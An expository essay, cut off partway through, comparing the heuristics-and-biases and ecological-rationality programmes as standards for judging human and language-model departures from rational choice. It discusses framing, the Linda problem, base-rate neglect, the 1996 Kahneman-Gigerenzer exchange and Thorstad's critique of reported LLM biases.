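# Heuristics and biases versus ecological rationality as standards for judging AI departures from rational choice

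## Background: rational-choice norms, the two research programmes and how language models are trained

Heuristics and biases and ecological rationality are two research programmes in the psychology of judgment and decision-making. Both study how people depart from logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the heuristics and biases programme in the 1970s, treated these departures as systematic errors. Gerd Gigerenzer, whose research group started the ecological rationality programme in the 1990s, holds that many of them are sensible ways of coping when full calculation is impossible. Language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, depart from some of the same rules, and their departures can also be interpreted in either way.

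Two problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory illustrate the disagreement. In the first, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. Most take the sure 500. In the second, a different group imagines receiving 2,000 and then chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Most choose the gamble. In both problems, the sure option leaves a person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves them with 1,000 or 2,000 at even odds, so the majority choice changes even though the final payoffs are identical.

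Kahneman and Tversky argued that people value changes from a reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. A gain of 500 therefore feels more than half as good as a gain of 1,000, so people prefer the sure gain. A loss of 500 likewise feels more than half as bad as a loss of 1,000, so they prefer the gamble. In their view this is a mistake, since the final amounts of money are the same in both versions of the choice.

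Psychologists call a change of choice that comes from describing the same outcomes in different words a framing effect. Gigerenzer would start with what listeners can infer from the wording. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) cites work by Craig McKenzie and others, according to which a speaker's choice of frame conveys an unspoken message. On this view, people who attend to the frame are inferring what the speaker means. The two gambles are hard to explain this way, because the problem states every outcome and probability and leaves little for the frame to convey. A defender has to add that people in the laboratory are following a habit that serves them well outside it.

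### The norms

The rule that the two majorities break between them belongs to expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. The theory starts from preferences over prospects, a prospect being a list of possible consequences with their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a standard set of axioms for such preferences:

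- Ordering. Preferences are complete, so that of any two prospects the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are also transitive: whoever prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.
- The Archimedean axiom. If the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. This rules out a consequence that is infinitely better than another.
- Independence. If the agent prefers P to Q, then mixing each of them with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

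John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy such axioms chooses as if maximizing

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the consequences, the p's their probabilities, and u a utility function that measures how much the agent values each consequence. The theorem is about representation. It does not by itself tell anyone to obey the axioms, and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern never gave them that reading in any edition of their book.

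Caution alone breaks none of these rules. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain why with Daniel Bernoulli's proposal that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. If it does, a gain of 800 has more than 80 per cent of the value of a gain of 1,000, and a person can choose a sure 800 over an 80 per cent chance of 1,000 without breaking a rule. A deviation is any departure from a rule of rational choice, whether or not it is an error, so neither majority choice in the two gambles is a deviation on its own. The two choices together are a deviation because no utility function over final sums of money allows both. Taking the sure option in the first problem requires u(1,500) to be greater than ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000), while gambling in the second requires it to be smaller.

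The axioms do not specify what counts as a consequence. Someone who treats "500 lost out of 2,000" and "500 gained on top of 1,000" as different consequences can make both choices and satisfy every axiom. But the theory then rules out very little, because almost any pair of choices is consistent if outcomes are distinguished finely enough.

The corresponding norm for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability. In its simplest form, the new odds on a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

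All of these are standards of coherence, meaning consistency among an agent's own beliefs or choices. Correspondence is a different kind of standard that measures success against the world, such as whether a forecast came true or a plan worked. An agent can be coherent without being successful. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe a person who believes that tails becomes more likely with each consecutive head. This person's probabilities may all be consistent with one another and obey the axioms, but they conflict with the ordinary belief that a coin has no memory. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that internal consistency is not enough for rational judgment. The two programmes therefore do not divide simply into one concerned with coherence and one concerned with success. The heuristics-and-biases experiments still rely mainly on coherence, and in *The Framing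 of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman took it as generally agreed that rational choices meet some elementary requirements of consistency.

Correspondence also has difficulties as a standard. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fewer than 3 per cent of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a detector that passes every transaction is right more than 97 per cent of the time but catches no fraud. Anyone scoring a decision rule against the world first has to say what the rule is for and how bad each kind of mistake is.

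### Heuristics and biases

In their 1974 article, the founding statement of the heuristics-and-biases programme, Tversky and Kahneman argue that people replace the hard task of assessing a probability with an easier one. They compare this with judging an object's distance by how sharp it looks. Distant objects do look more blurred, so the rule has some validity, but it also makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. The error is systematic, and an experimenter can predict its direction, because it comes from the same rule that makes the judgment possible.

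Tversky and Kahneman describe three heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. With representativeness, people judge the probability that something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some had been told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the numbers were the other way round. By Bayes' rule, the prior odds on an engineer are 7 to 3 in one condition and 3 to 7 in the other. The sketch has the same likelihood ratio in both, so the final odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. Participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same answers. Those given no sketch used the proportions correctly, but those given a sketch that Tversky and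 Kahneman had written to be worthless as evidence put the probability of an engineer at one half, whichever proportions they had been told.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have r as their third letter than as their first, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letter. Anchoring is insufficient adjustment from a starting value. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

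Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the heuristics are in general quite useful, and they found the same biases in researchers with statistical training who were thinking intuitively, so their programme does not amount to a claim that people are stupid. But they emphasised failure. According to Gigerenzer, the psychologist Lola Lopes complained in 1991 that they never cite a single case of a heuristic working well.

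They also argued that a lifetime of experience does not cure the biases because people do not notice or organise the evidence that would correct them. For example, average word length varies more between successive lines of a book than between successive pages. Every reader has seen the evidence for this, but nobody learns about sample size from it because nobody attends to average word length. Similarly, people do not group their past predictions by how confident they were, so they never discover that, say, only half of their "90 per cent" predictions came true.

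### Ecological rationality and the size of worlds

The rival programme descends from Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. Simon wanted a concept of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have in the environments where they live. He later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which cut only together. On this view, no one can call a strategy irrational without also examining the environment in which it is used.

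Gigerenzer turned the metaphor into a definition, in which a heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the environment where someone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird among plants that teem with insects, few of them in flight. The bird does better there by picking insects off the leaves than by chasing them through the air, though the reverse would be true in a different environment. Researchers in this tradition therefore write a heuristic as an explicit procedure, test it against rival procedures on new data, and look for the conditions under which it performs best, which it sometimes does with less information than its rivals use. Both schools accept that heuristics are biased, but they disagree about whether the bias is necessarily a sign of irrationality. Gigerenzer holds that nobody can tell without looking at the task.

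His programme still requires some coherence. A heuristic that uses cues in order from best to worst cannot be run without a transitive ranking of those cues.

The other half of Gigerenzer's case concerns how far the classical norms reach. He draws on Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave expected utility theory its modern Bayesian form. Savage worked with what he called small worlds, in which the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence, and an action is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to extend the approach to one's whole life, and added that it was beyond anyone's power even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, makes the same point about Savage and complains that modern Bayesians treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.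 Binmore calls anything outside a small world a large world.

Gigerenzer sorts decision problems accordingly:

| Situation | What the agent knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | All states and consequences, and their probabilities | Roulette, a lottery |
| Ambiguity | All states and consequences, but not the probabilities | A slot machine with an undisclosed bias |
| Uncertainty | Not all the states or consequences | Launching a new product |
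| Intractability | A well-defined problem whose best solution nobody can compute | Chess |

Risk and ambiguity are small worlds, where Gigerenzer accepts the axioms as the standard for rational choice. He thinks they lose that status in the other two situations. Under his scheme the two gambles are cases of risk, so he has less room to defend the majority choices than his general tone might suggest.

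Uncertainty and intractability are different limits, and the difference is important for machines. Gigerenzer illustrates intractability with a politician who wants the shortest tour of 50 cities. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible tours, too many for any computer to check. Such problems can sometimes be solved without checking every tour, as George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson showed in 1954 when they found the shortest tour of 49 American cities. Better algorithms and faster hardware make more problems tractable, but they help much less with uncertainty, because no amount of computing supplies a possibility that is missing from the list of those considered.

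In defence of expected utility, the economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, which would make the distinction between risk and uncertainty unnecessary. A more modest defence, which Simon recognized as one of two ways to proceed, is to build a small-world model of the large-world problem, solve the model, and hope that the solution carries over. Whether it does is a question about correspondence that one has to answer case by case.

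### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge corpus, most of it human writing. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually follows. It does this by reducing a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token follows a given stretch of text.

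So pretraining rewards a kind of correspondence, but the network has to match text rather than the world directly. If the people who wrote the corpus neglect base rates, a network that predicts their writing well will reproduce the neglect. The corpus also contains psychology papers and textbooks that give the famous problems along with their official answers.

In post-training, developers first tune the network on examples of instructions with good responses. Then human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer a rater will prefer, and the developers tune the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which are often but not always accurate. In reinforcement learning on scored tasks, the model makes many attempts at problems that a program can mark, such as calculations with known results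 or software with tests to pass, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. This rewards correct answers, but only on tasks that can be marked this way. None of these stages, as developers usually run them, checks whether a model's choices in one conversation are consistent with its choices in another.

When a trained model answers a question, software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer can vary from run to run. A model that picks the sure 500 once may pick it 95 times in a hundred or only 55, and researchers can't tell which from a single answer. They have to repeat the questions before they can show that a model's preferences violate transitivity.

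### What depends on the reading

Suppose a language model answers both gambles as most people do. If this is an error, better training ought to remove it and others like it, and a sufficiently well-trained system should come to resemble an expected-utility maximizer. People who argue about how advanced AI will behave often assume such a system, partly on the grounds that an incoherent agent can be exploited. If the deviation is an adaptation, further training may preserve or even strengthen it, because training reinforces behaviour that succeeds in the training environment.

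Neither inference follows automatically. Tversky and Kahneman's account of learning implies that an error can persist through any amount of experience if the feedback does not expose it, and a training procedure gives feedback only on what it scores. An adaptation can disappear when the environment that made it useful changes. A network may also show a human deviation simply because it learned from human text. In that case, the deviation may have been an adaptation for the writers but do nothing for the network except improve its predictions of their text.

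Still, the two readings lead to different predictions. On the first, a model trained on enough scored problems should add the 500 to the 1,000, treat the two gambles as the same, and carry this consistency over to other choices. On the second, the model might well do this in the textbook problem, where the text states every outcome, but keep responding to whether a user describes an ordinary decision in terms of gains or losses, because the user's wording is evidence about the situation.

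## When breaking a rule of logic or probability counts as an error

The conjunction rule is among the most secure rules of probability. The probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of B alone, because B is true whenever both are true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for cases in which people break this rule. In their best-known case, participants read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

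Of 142 undergraduates, 85 per cent chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, since the sketch resembles a feminist bank teller more than it resembles a bank teller. When they left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

An answer that breaks a rule is an error only if the person was answering the question the rule applies to. Some participants might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", because the other option mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman considered this possibility and tried several other versions of the question.

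| Task | Who answered | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
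| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

### What "probable" means

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, thinks the fault lies in the question. The Oxford English Dictionary's meanings for "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth", and neither has to obey the conjunction rule. The word "and" also has more than one meaning. He cites studies in which 20 to 50 per cent of participants seemed to infer that the plain bank teller was not a feminist, while 10 to 20 per cent seemed to read the longer option as "if Linda is a bank teller, she is a feminist". In his view, people who interpret the words in these ways are intelligently working out what a speaker means, not committing a fallacy.

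He also has a philosophical objection. Frequentists hold that probability describes repeated events, such as the share of heads in a long run of tosses, so on their view the rule does not apply to a single case like Linda. This objection is much weaker than the point about language. On any theory of probability, a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" wins, and it may also win when the other loses. More than half of the students still picked the worse bet.

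Two other problems in the 1983 article also cast doubt on the point about language. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, the physicians ranked a typical symptom combined with an unusual one above the unusual one alone in 91 per cent of cases. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had not taken a single symptom to mean the patient's only symptom. The other problem does not use the word "probable". Participants choose a sequence of colours and win $25 if it turns up on successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. RGRRR is a better choice than GRGRRR, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one. Yet 65 per cent of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which has a higher proportion of green.

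The article also proposes a test for using the word "fallacy". An answer qualifies only if most people who gave it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they made a real mistake, that the mistake was conceptual and not just verbal, and that they should have known better. In an earlier study by Tversky and Kahneman, most participants thought a description more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. The two left open whether this was a fallacy, because people may use "teacher" in a sense that excludes PE teachers. A group of physicians who discussed their answers came close to passing the test, since most seemed surprised and dismayed and did not defend what they had said. The students are harder to classify, as one of them accepted the rule but then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

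So the 85 per cent probably includes both people who misread the question and people who reasoned badly about it. On the rating scale, violations fell from 82 to 57 per cent when the wording ruled out one misreading. This suggests that misreading matters a good deal, but the bets and the die show that it cannot explain all the violations.

### Asking how many

The manipulation that helped most came from Tversky and Kahneman themselves. They described a health survey and asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students who answered, 65 per cent gave a higher answer to the second question. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions began "how many of the 100", only 25 per cent gave a higher answer to the second. That fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men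 were over 55.

Gigerenzer gave this finding far more weight than its discoverers had. He reports that violations in the Linda problem drop from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less when experimenters ask how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In 2024 he added that the developmental psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had also asked about frequencies and found that even 12-year-olds understand that a subset cannot be larger than the set.

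There are two explanations for why people make fewer conjunction errors when asked "how many" instead of "how probable". Gigerenzer argues that "how many" has one meaning while "probable" has several. Tversky and Kahneman argue that thinking of individual cases lets people see that one group lies inside the other. Showing each person only one of the two questions helps separate these explanations, because the wording is still clear but there are no longer two groups to compare. Kahneman and Tversky ran this test in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), using 1,000 imaginary women who fit Linda's description. Of the students who estimated both numbers, 64 per cent obeyed the conjunction rule. But among students who saw only one question, the median estimate was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. The groups were small (just over 30 students each),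 but the difference was large and in the direction that representativeness predicts.

Gigerenzer replied that this is not an inconsistency, because no single person gave both answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared that argument with refusing to believe a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. A simpler reply is that feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers in the same thousand women, so whatever the true numbers were, at least one group's median was far off. That is an error by the standard of correspondence, which Gigerenzer prefers to coherence.

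Frequency questions don't guarantee accuracy in other tasks either. Kahneman and Tversky describe a study in which students answered 72 per cent of questions about psychology correctly. The students' average confidence in single answers was 81 per cent, nine points too high, but their average estimate of how many they had got right was 63 per cent, nine points too low. Gigerenzer accepts that frequency judgments can fail, and says that his models predict when they will.

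### Base rates and random drawing

In Kahneman and Tversky's engineer-lawyer experiment, published in 1973, participants' average estimate of the probability that a person from a group was an engineer was only 5 percentage points higher when they were told the group had 70 engineers than when they were told it had 30.

Those proportions matter only if someone picked the sketch at random. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) give the example of guessing the profession of a man at a dean's birthday party. Starting from the national share of men in each profession would be a poor strategy, because the man is not there by random draw. They therefore distinguish base-rate neglect, where people do not use the proportions, from the base-rate fallacy, where people do not use them but should. Kahneman and Tversky had told participants that the sketches were picked at random,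 although they had written them for the experiment. Gigerenzer and his colleagues suspected that telling people this was not enough to make them treat the proportions as relevant.

In a repeat of the experiment with 97 students in Constance, about half read the usual assurance that the sketches had been drawn at random. The others looked at ten sheets of paper marked E for engineer or L for lawyer in the stated proportions, watched the experimenter fold them and shake them in an urn, and drew one. Changing the proportion of engineers moved the average estimate that the person was an engineer by 9.8 points among students who read the assurance and by 17.3 points among those who drew a sheet. Bayes' rule required a change of roughly 28 points in both groups. For the sketch written to give no evidence of profession, the change was 1.2 points among those who read the assurance and 17.8 among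 those who drew a sheet.

The drawing was partly staged. Every sheet in an urn carried the same description, so that all the students would judge the same six men. This doesn't invalidate the result, because what people should conclude depends on what they have reason to believe. For the same reason, Gigerenzer cannot fault the 1973 experiment merely because its sketches were made up. He must also claim that the participants doubted or ignored the assurance, and he and his colleagues admit that nobody had asked them about their suspicions.

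Arithmetic explains part of the original finding. Suppose a sketch fits 70 per cent of engineers and 40 per cent of lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the person described has an 80 per cent chance of being an engineer if the group has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and a 43 per cent chance if those numbers are reversed, a difference of 37 points. If the sketch fits 95 per cent of engineers and 3 per cent of lawyers, the answers are 99 and 93 per cent, a difference of only 6 points. Kahneman and Tversky used strongly stereotyped sketches, so the group's proportions would have had a small effect even on perfect Bayesians' answers. This cannot excuse the answers to the uninformative sketch, though, because the proportions were the only useful information there.

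Gigerenzer and colleagues then tested the same calculation with football games. Students were told how many of its 34 games a team had won in a season and the half-time score of one randomly chosen game, and judged the probability that the team had won that game. The median answers followed Bayes' rule closely, as if the students thought a one-goal lead at half-time was twice as common in games won as in other games. None of them reported judging by resemblance alone, which about a fifth had done in the engineer-lawyer problem. In the actual 1985/86 season, a one-goal lead was about three times as common in games won, so the students combined the evidence coherently but misjudged its strength.

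The form of the numbers matters too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, show that Bayes' rule takes less computation with counts than with probabilities. Take the sketch that fits 70 per cent of engineers and 40 per cent of lawyers, in a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With probabilities, one has to work out

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43.

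When the problem is stated in counts, the sketch fits 21 engineers and 28 lawyers, so the chance that it describes an engineer is 21 out of 49. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to factor it in separately. According to Gigerenzer, using counts like these roughly tripled the share of Bayesian answers, to about half.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that people still give base rates too little weight in studies where they draw at random themselves, for example by taking numbered balls from a bingo cage. They also pointed out that in the urn experiment the answers to all six sketches deviated from Bayes' rule in the direction that representativeness predicts. They concluded that people underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them. Gigerenzer still writes that the fallacy "largely disappeared" when people drew from the urn. But the answers in his own data went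 a little under two-thirds of the way to Bayes' rule, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's description better. The football result is stronger evidence for his side.

### What a choice of words tells a listener

Framing raises the same question about norms, because the rule that it shouldn't change people's choices assumes that two descriptions of the same outcome give the listener the same information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) tested this assumption with a glass filled to the middle. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had been full before, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had been full. Shlomi Sher and McKenzie (2006) called this effect information leakage, meaning that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can be evidence about something neither one states.

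Under Bayes' rule, the listener should treat the speaker's wording as evidence. Suppose speakers call a half-filled glass "half empty" 60 per cent of the time if it used to be full and 20 per cent of the time if it used to be empty. Hearing "half empty" should then triple the odds that the glass used to be full. Likewise, if surgeons tend to quote a survival rate when they think an operation is a good option and a death rate when they do not, a patient who hears "90 in 100 survive" has some reason to feel encouraged.

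This defence works only if the listener does not know why the speaker chose the words. It does not cover someone who knows that a coin toss decided the wording, or who sees both descriptions side by side and still prefers different options under each. In a typical framing experiment, participants are randomly assigned a version, so the wording carries no information about the outcomes, but they usually cannot know this. They may then be making a sound inference from a false assumption about the speaker, which is a different kind of mistake from failing to see that two sums are equal.

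### The 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer argued in a 1991 chapter, *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, that most of the supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky's reply, addressed mainly to him, appeared in *Psychological Review* in 1996, followed immediately by his answer.

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "normative agnosticism" for the refusal to hold judgments about single events to any standard. They asked whether it is not a mistake to give both an event and its opposite a probability of 0.99. They also observed that most people would regard it as true, rather than meaningless, to say that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year.

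Gigerenzer objected that the last answer is easy to change. Asked whether a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week or within a year, a sensible person may say "within a week", assuming that the question contrasts this week with the rest of the year. He is surely right about how people would take the question. But someone who means "this week and not later" has not broken the conjunction rule, so the example shows that experimenters can misread an answer, not that the rule fails once its terms have a fixed meaning. His other, stronger reply was that it is odd to defend a norm by appealing to ordinary people's opinions when the research is meant to show that ordinary people violate it.

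In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas later concluded that the label of agnosticism was unfair. On his reading, Gigerenzer accepts that norms for single events exist but objects that researchers took the content of those norms for granted. Gigerenzer (2001) likewise says that one has to construct a norm for the problem at hand, after looking at the situation and which group of similar cases people have in mind. Some of the norms that researchers take for granted also conflict. Gigerenzer gives the example of a judgment that violates modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", but satisfies Bayes' rule.

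Gigerenzer also complained that "representativeness" is too vague an explanation to be wrong. Researchers can say that people who neglect base rates judged by resemblance, and that people who give base rates too much weight anchored on them. He thought it worse for a theory to be indeterminate than false, because nobody can improve an indeterminate one. Kahneman and Tversky replied that resemblance needs no definition in advance, since an experimenter can ask one group of people to rank outcomes by resemblance and another by probability, and then compare the rankings. In the 1983 study, the two average rankings for Linda correlated at 0.98.

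That is a real test, and the predicted result with 1,000 women could have failed to appear. But the theory cannot predict when people will go by resemblance and when they will use the base rate, as they did in the football problem, so Gigerenzer's complaint is right on that point. The two sides even disagreed about how many biases Kahneman and Tversky's 1974 article covered. Kahneman and Tversky counted 12, of which two involved probabilities of single events, to show that the dispute over such probabilities affected little of their work. Gigerenzer counted 13, of which five involved single events.

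### Whether the sides differ only in emphasis

*Ending the Rationality Wars*, by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, argues that most of the conflict disappears once both sides give up their more extravagant claims. One side has found many problems on which people reason badly, the other has found many on which they reason well, and both findings can be true.

This is right for much of the evidence. Both sides accept that stating problems in counts reduces violations of the conjunction rule, and that people use base rates more in some settings than in others. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote that there was less psychological disagreement than there seemed to be. But Gigerenzer rejects the settlement. He says the three philosophers treat the dispute as one side calling the glass of rationality half empty and the other calling it half full, when the two sides disagree about what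 is in the glass.

His argument is the stronger one, because nobody can count errors without first deciding what an error is. If a participant takes "bank teller" to exclude feminists, Tversky and Kahneman count an error and Gigerenzer doesn't, even if both sides agree completely about what the participant was thinking. Samuels and colleagues allow for this. After arguing that the dispute disappears, they discuss the disagreements that remain, and they accept that Gigerenzer's frequentism gives him different standards.

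### Whether abler reasoners show which norm is right

Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) that one kind of experiment can bear on a disagreement about norms. Paul Slovic and Tversky had suggested in the 1970s that the better people understand a rule of choice, the more they accept it. Stanovich and West extended this idea to cognitive ability, which they measured mainly by scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. They reasoned that if abler people give the textbook answer more often, that is evidence for the textbook norm, and if they don't, the experimenters may have chosen the wrong norm.

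Students who obeyed the conjunction rule on the Linda problem had higher scores. Abler students were also more likely to give the textbook answer on logical arguments with unbelievable conclusions and on the abstract version of the selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if … then" rule. On some base-rate problems, however, they were no more likely to give it, and sometimes less likely. In one of these problems, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and the rest blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The usual Bayesian answer is that there is a 41 per cent probability that the cab was blue. Critics had already disputed this answer. Gigerenzer cites Michael Birnbaum, who had shown in 1983 that the right answer depends on what one assumes about how witnesses make their judgments.

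Stanovich and West called the defenders of human rationality "Panglossians", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes that all is for the best. When most people depart from a norm, a Panglossian can blame a momentary slip, say that the experimenter chose the wrong norm, or say that the participants understood the task differently. Each explanation is sometimes correct. Critics object that defenders choose these explanations after seeing the results, and always to show that the majority was right, so that no result could count as irrational.

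The label "Panglossian" is only half fair to Gigerenzer, because he made predictions that could fail, which a strict Panglossian would never do. He predicted from the ambiguity of "probable" that counts would help, and they did. The same idea implied that counts would also help people who saw only one question, but they did not.

The evidence from ability also has weaknesses. Admission tests reward people for reading a question as the examiner intends and for setting aside what they would normally infer from context, so high scorers who get the Linda problem right may just be better at guessing what the psychologist wants. Their advantage also depends on seeing both options. Tversky and Kahneman found that training in statistics made no difference when different people judged the conjunction and its parts. In 2008 Stanovich and West reported much the same for ability, which barely predicted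 the Linda effect or framing effects when each participant saw only one version. Ability and training seem to help people notice that a rule applies, without making them less inclined to judge by resemblance.

The conjunction rule follows from the meaning of "and" in logic, so it holds whether or not clever students follow it. Evidence about who gives which answer is most useful when a norm is least certain. It is therefore more useful for the cab problem, where the standard answer depends on unstated assumptions.

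### Questions to ask before calling a deviation an error

Anyone who wants to call a deviation an error, in a person or in a language model, has to answer several questions first.

- What did the respondent take the question to mean? Asking for an explanation is one way to find out. A better way is to have respondents sort concrete cases, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they asked students which sequences of won and lost sets fitted the statement that a tennis player would "lose the first set".
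- Do the conditions hold under which the rule applies? Base rates require a random draw or something close to it, and indifference to wording requires that the choice of words carries no information.
- Did one and the same agent give the conflicting answers? With people, an experiment that shows each person a single version cannot establish this. With a language model it can, because the same network can answer both versions in separate conversations with no memory of the other.
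- Does the deviation survive when both versions are in plain view? If it does not, the respondent knows the rule and failed to notice that it applied, and a remedy would have to work on noticing.
- What would count against the excuse? A claim that the respondent understood the task differently should predict some change of wording that makes the deviation go away.
- What does the deviation cost, and by whose goals? A broken rule may do no harm outside the laboratory, and Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found little evidence of real-world costs when they searched for it.

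## Three alleged biases in language models, and whether any norm was broken

When a language model answers the classic problems as people do, researchers usually report a bias. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the later version of a 2023 paper, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad questions whether they should. He examines three such reports and, as Gigerenzer did with the Linda and engineer problems, asks which norm applies to each task and whether the answer broke it. He finds no clear breach in any of them. His defence is convincing for a model that labelled drug interactions, but much weaker for a model that had to choose which cards to turn over.

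The models in these tests are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The arguments about norms do not depend on the models' age.

### A human stand-in

Thorstad, like the researchers who allege these biases, uses "bias" as a criticism, meaning a departure from a genuine norm. But many philosophers doubt that any norms apply to language models, which may lack consciousness, unified agency or voluntary control. He therefore adopts what he calls a surrogate account, on which a model has a cognitive bias if the same output, or the same process behind it, would be a cognitive bias in a human. For example, people who have seen a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous actors tend to remember more women than men, because the famous names come to mind more easily. If that is a bias in people, a model that gives the same answer under similar conditions has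 the same bias.

One objection is that machines may be subject to different norms than humans. Thorstad replies that this would first weaken the case of those who allege bias, since finding a human bias in a model would then not show that anything is wrong with the model. But even if that reply weakens their case, the model might still break norms of its own. Excuses for human biases also tend to rest on human limits. A person judging a list from memory can be excused because famous names are easier to recall, whereas a language model usually has the whole list in its prompt and could count.

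Rathkopf (2026) warns of the opposite danger in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Evaluators may dismiss a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently, or overlook incidental obstacles that hide an ability the model has. A standard that covers only human errors can lead evaluators to make both mistakes, and it includes no term for errors that no human would make.

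### Which cards to turn over

In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and the participant has to pick the cards that would show whether the rule is true. Only a D paired with some other number can break it, so the logical answer is D and 7. Whatever is behind the 3, the rule survives. Most people nevertheless choose D and 3, and far fewer than one in ten choose correctly. (Thorstad's own version has playing-card values on both sides, and shows an ace, a king, a two and a seven. Strictly, one would then have to turn the king as well, because there might be an ace behind it.)

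In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the task as an experiment. They want to know which of two hypotheses is true: that every D comes with a 3, or that a D makes a 3 no more likely than usual. Uncertainty between the hypotheses has a standard measure, Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h),

which is one bit when the two are equally probable. The value of turning a card is the amount by which it can be expected to reduce H.

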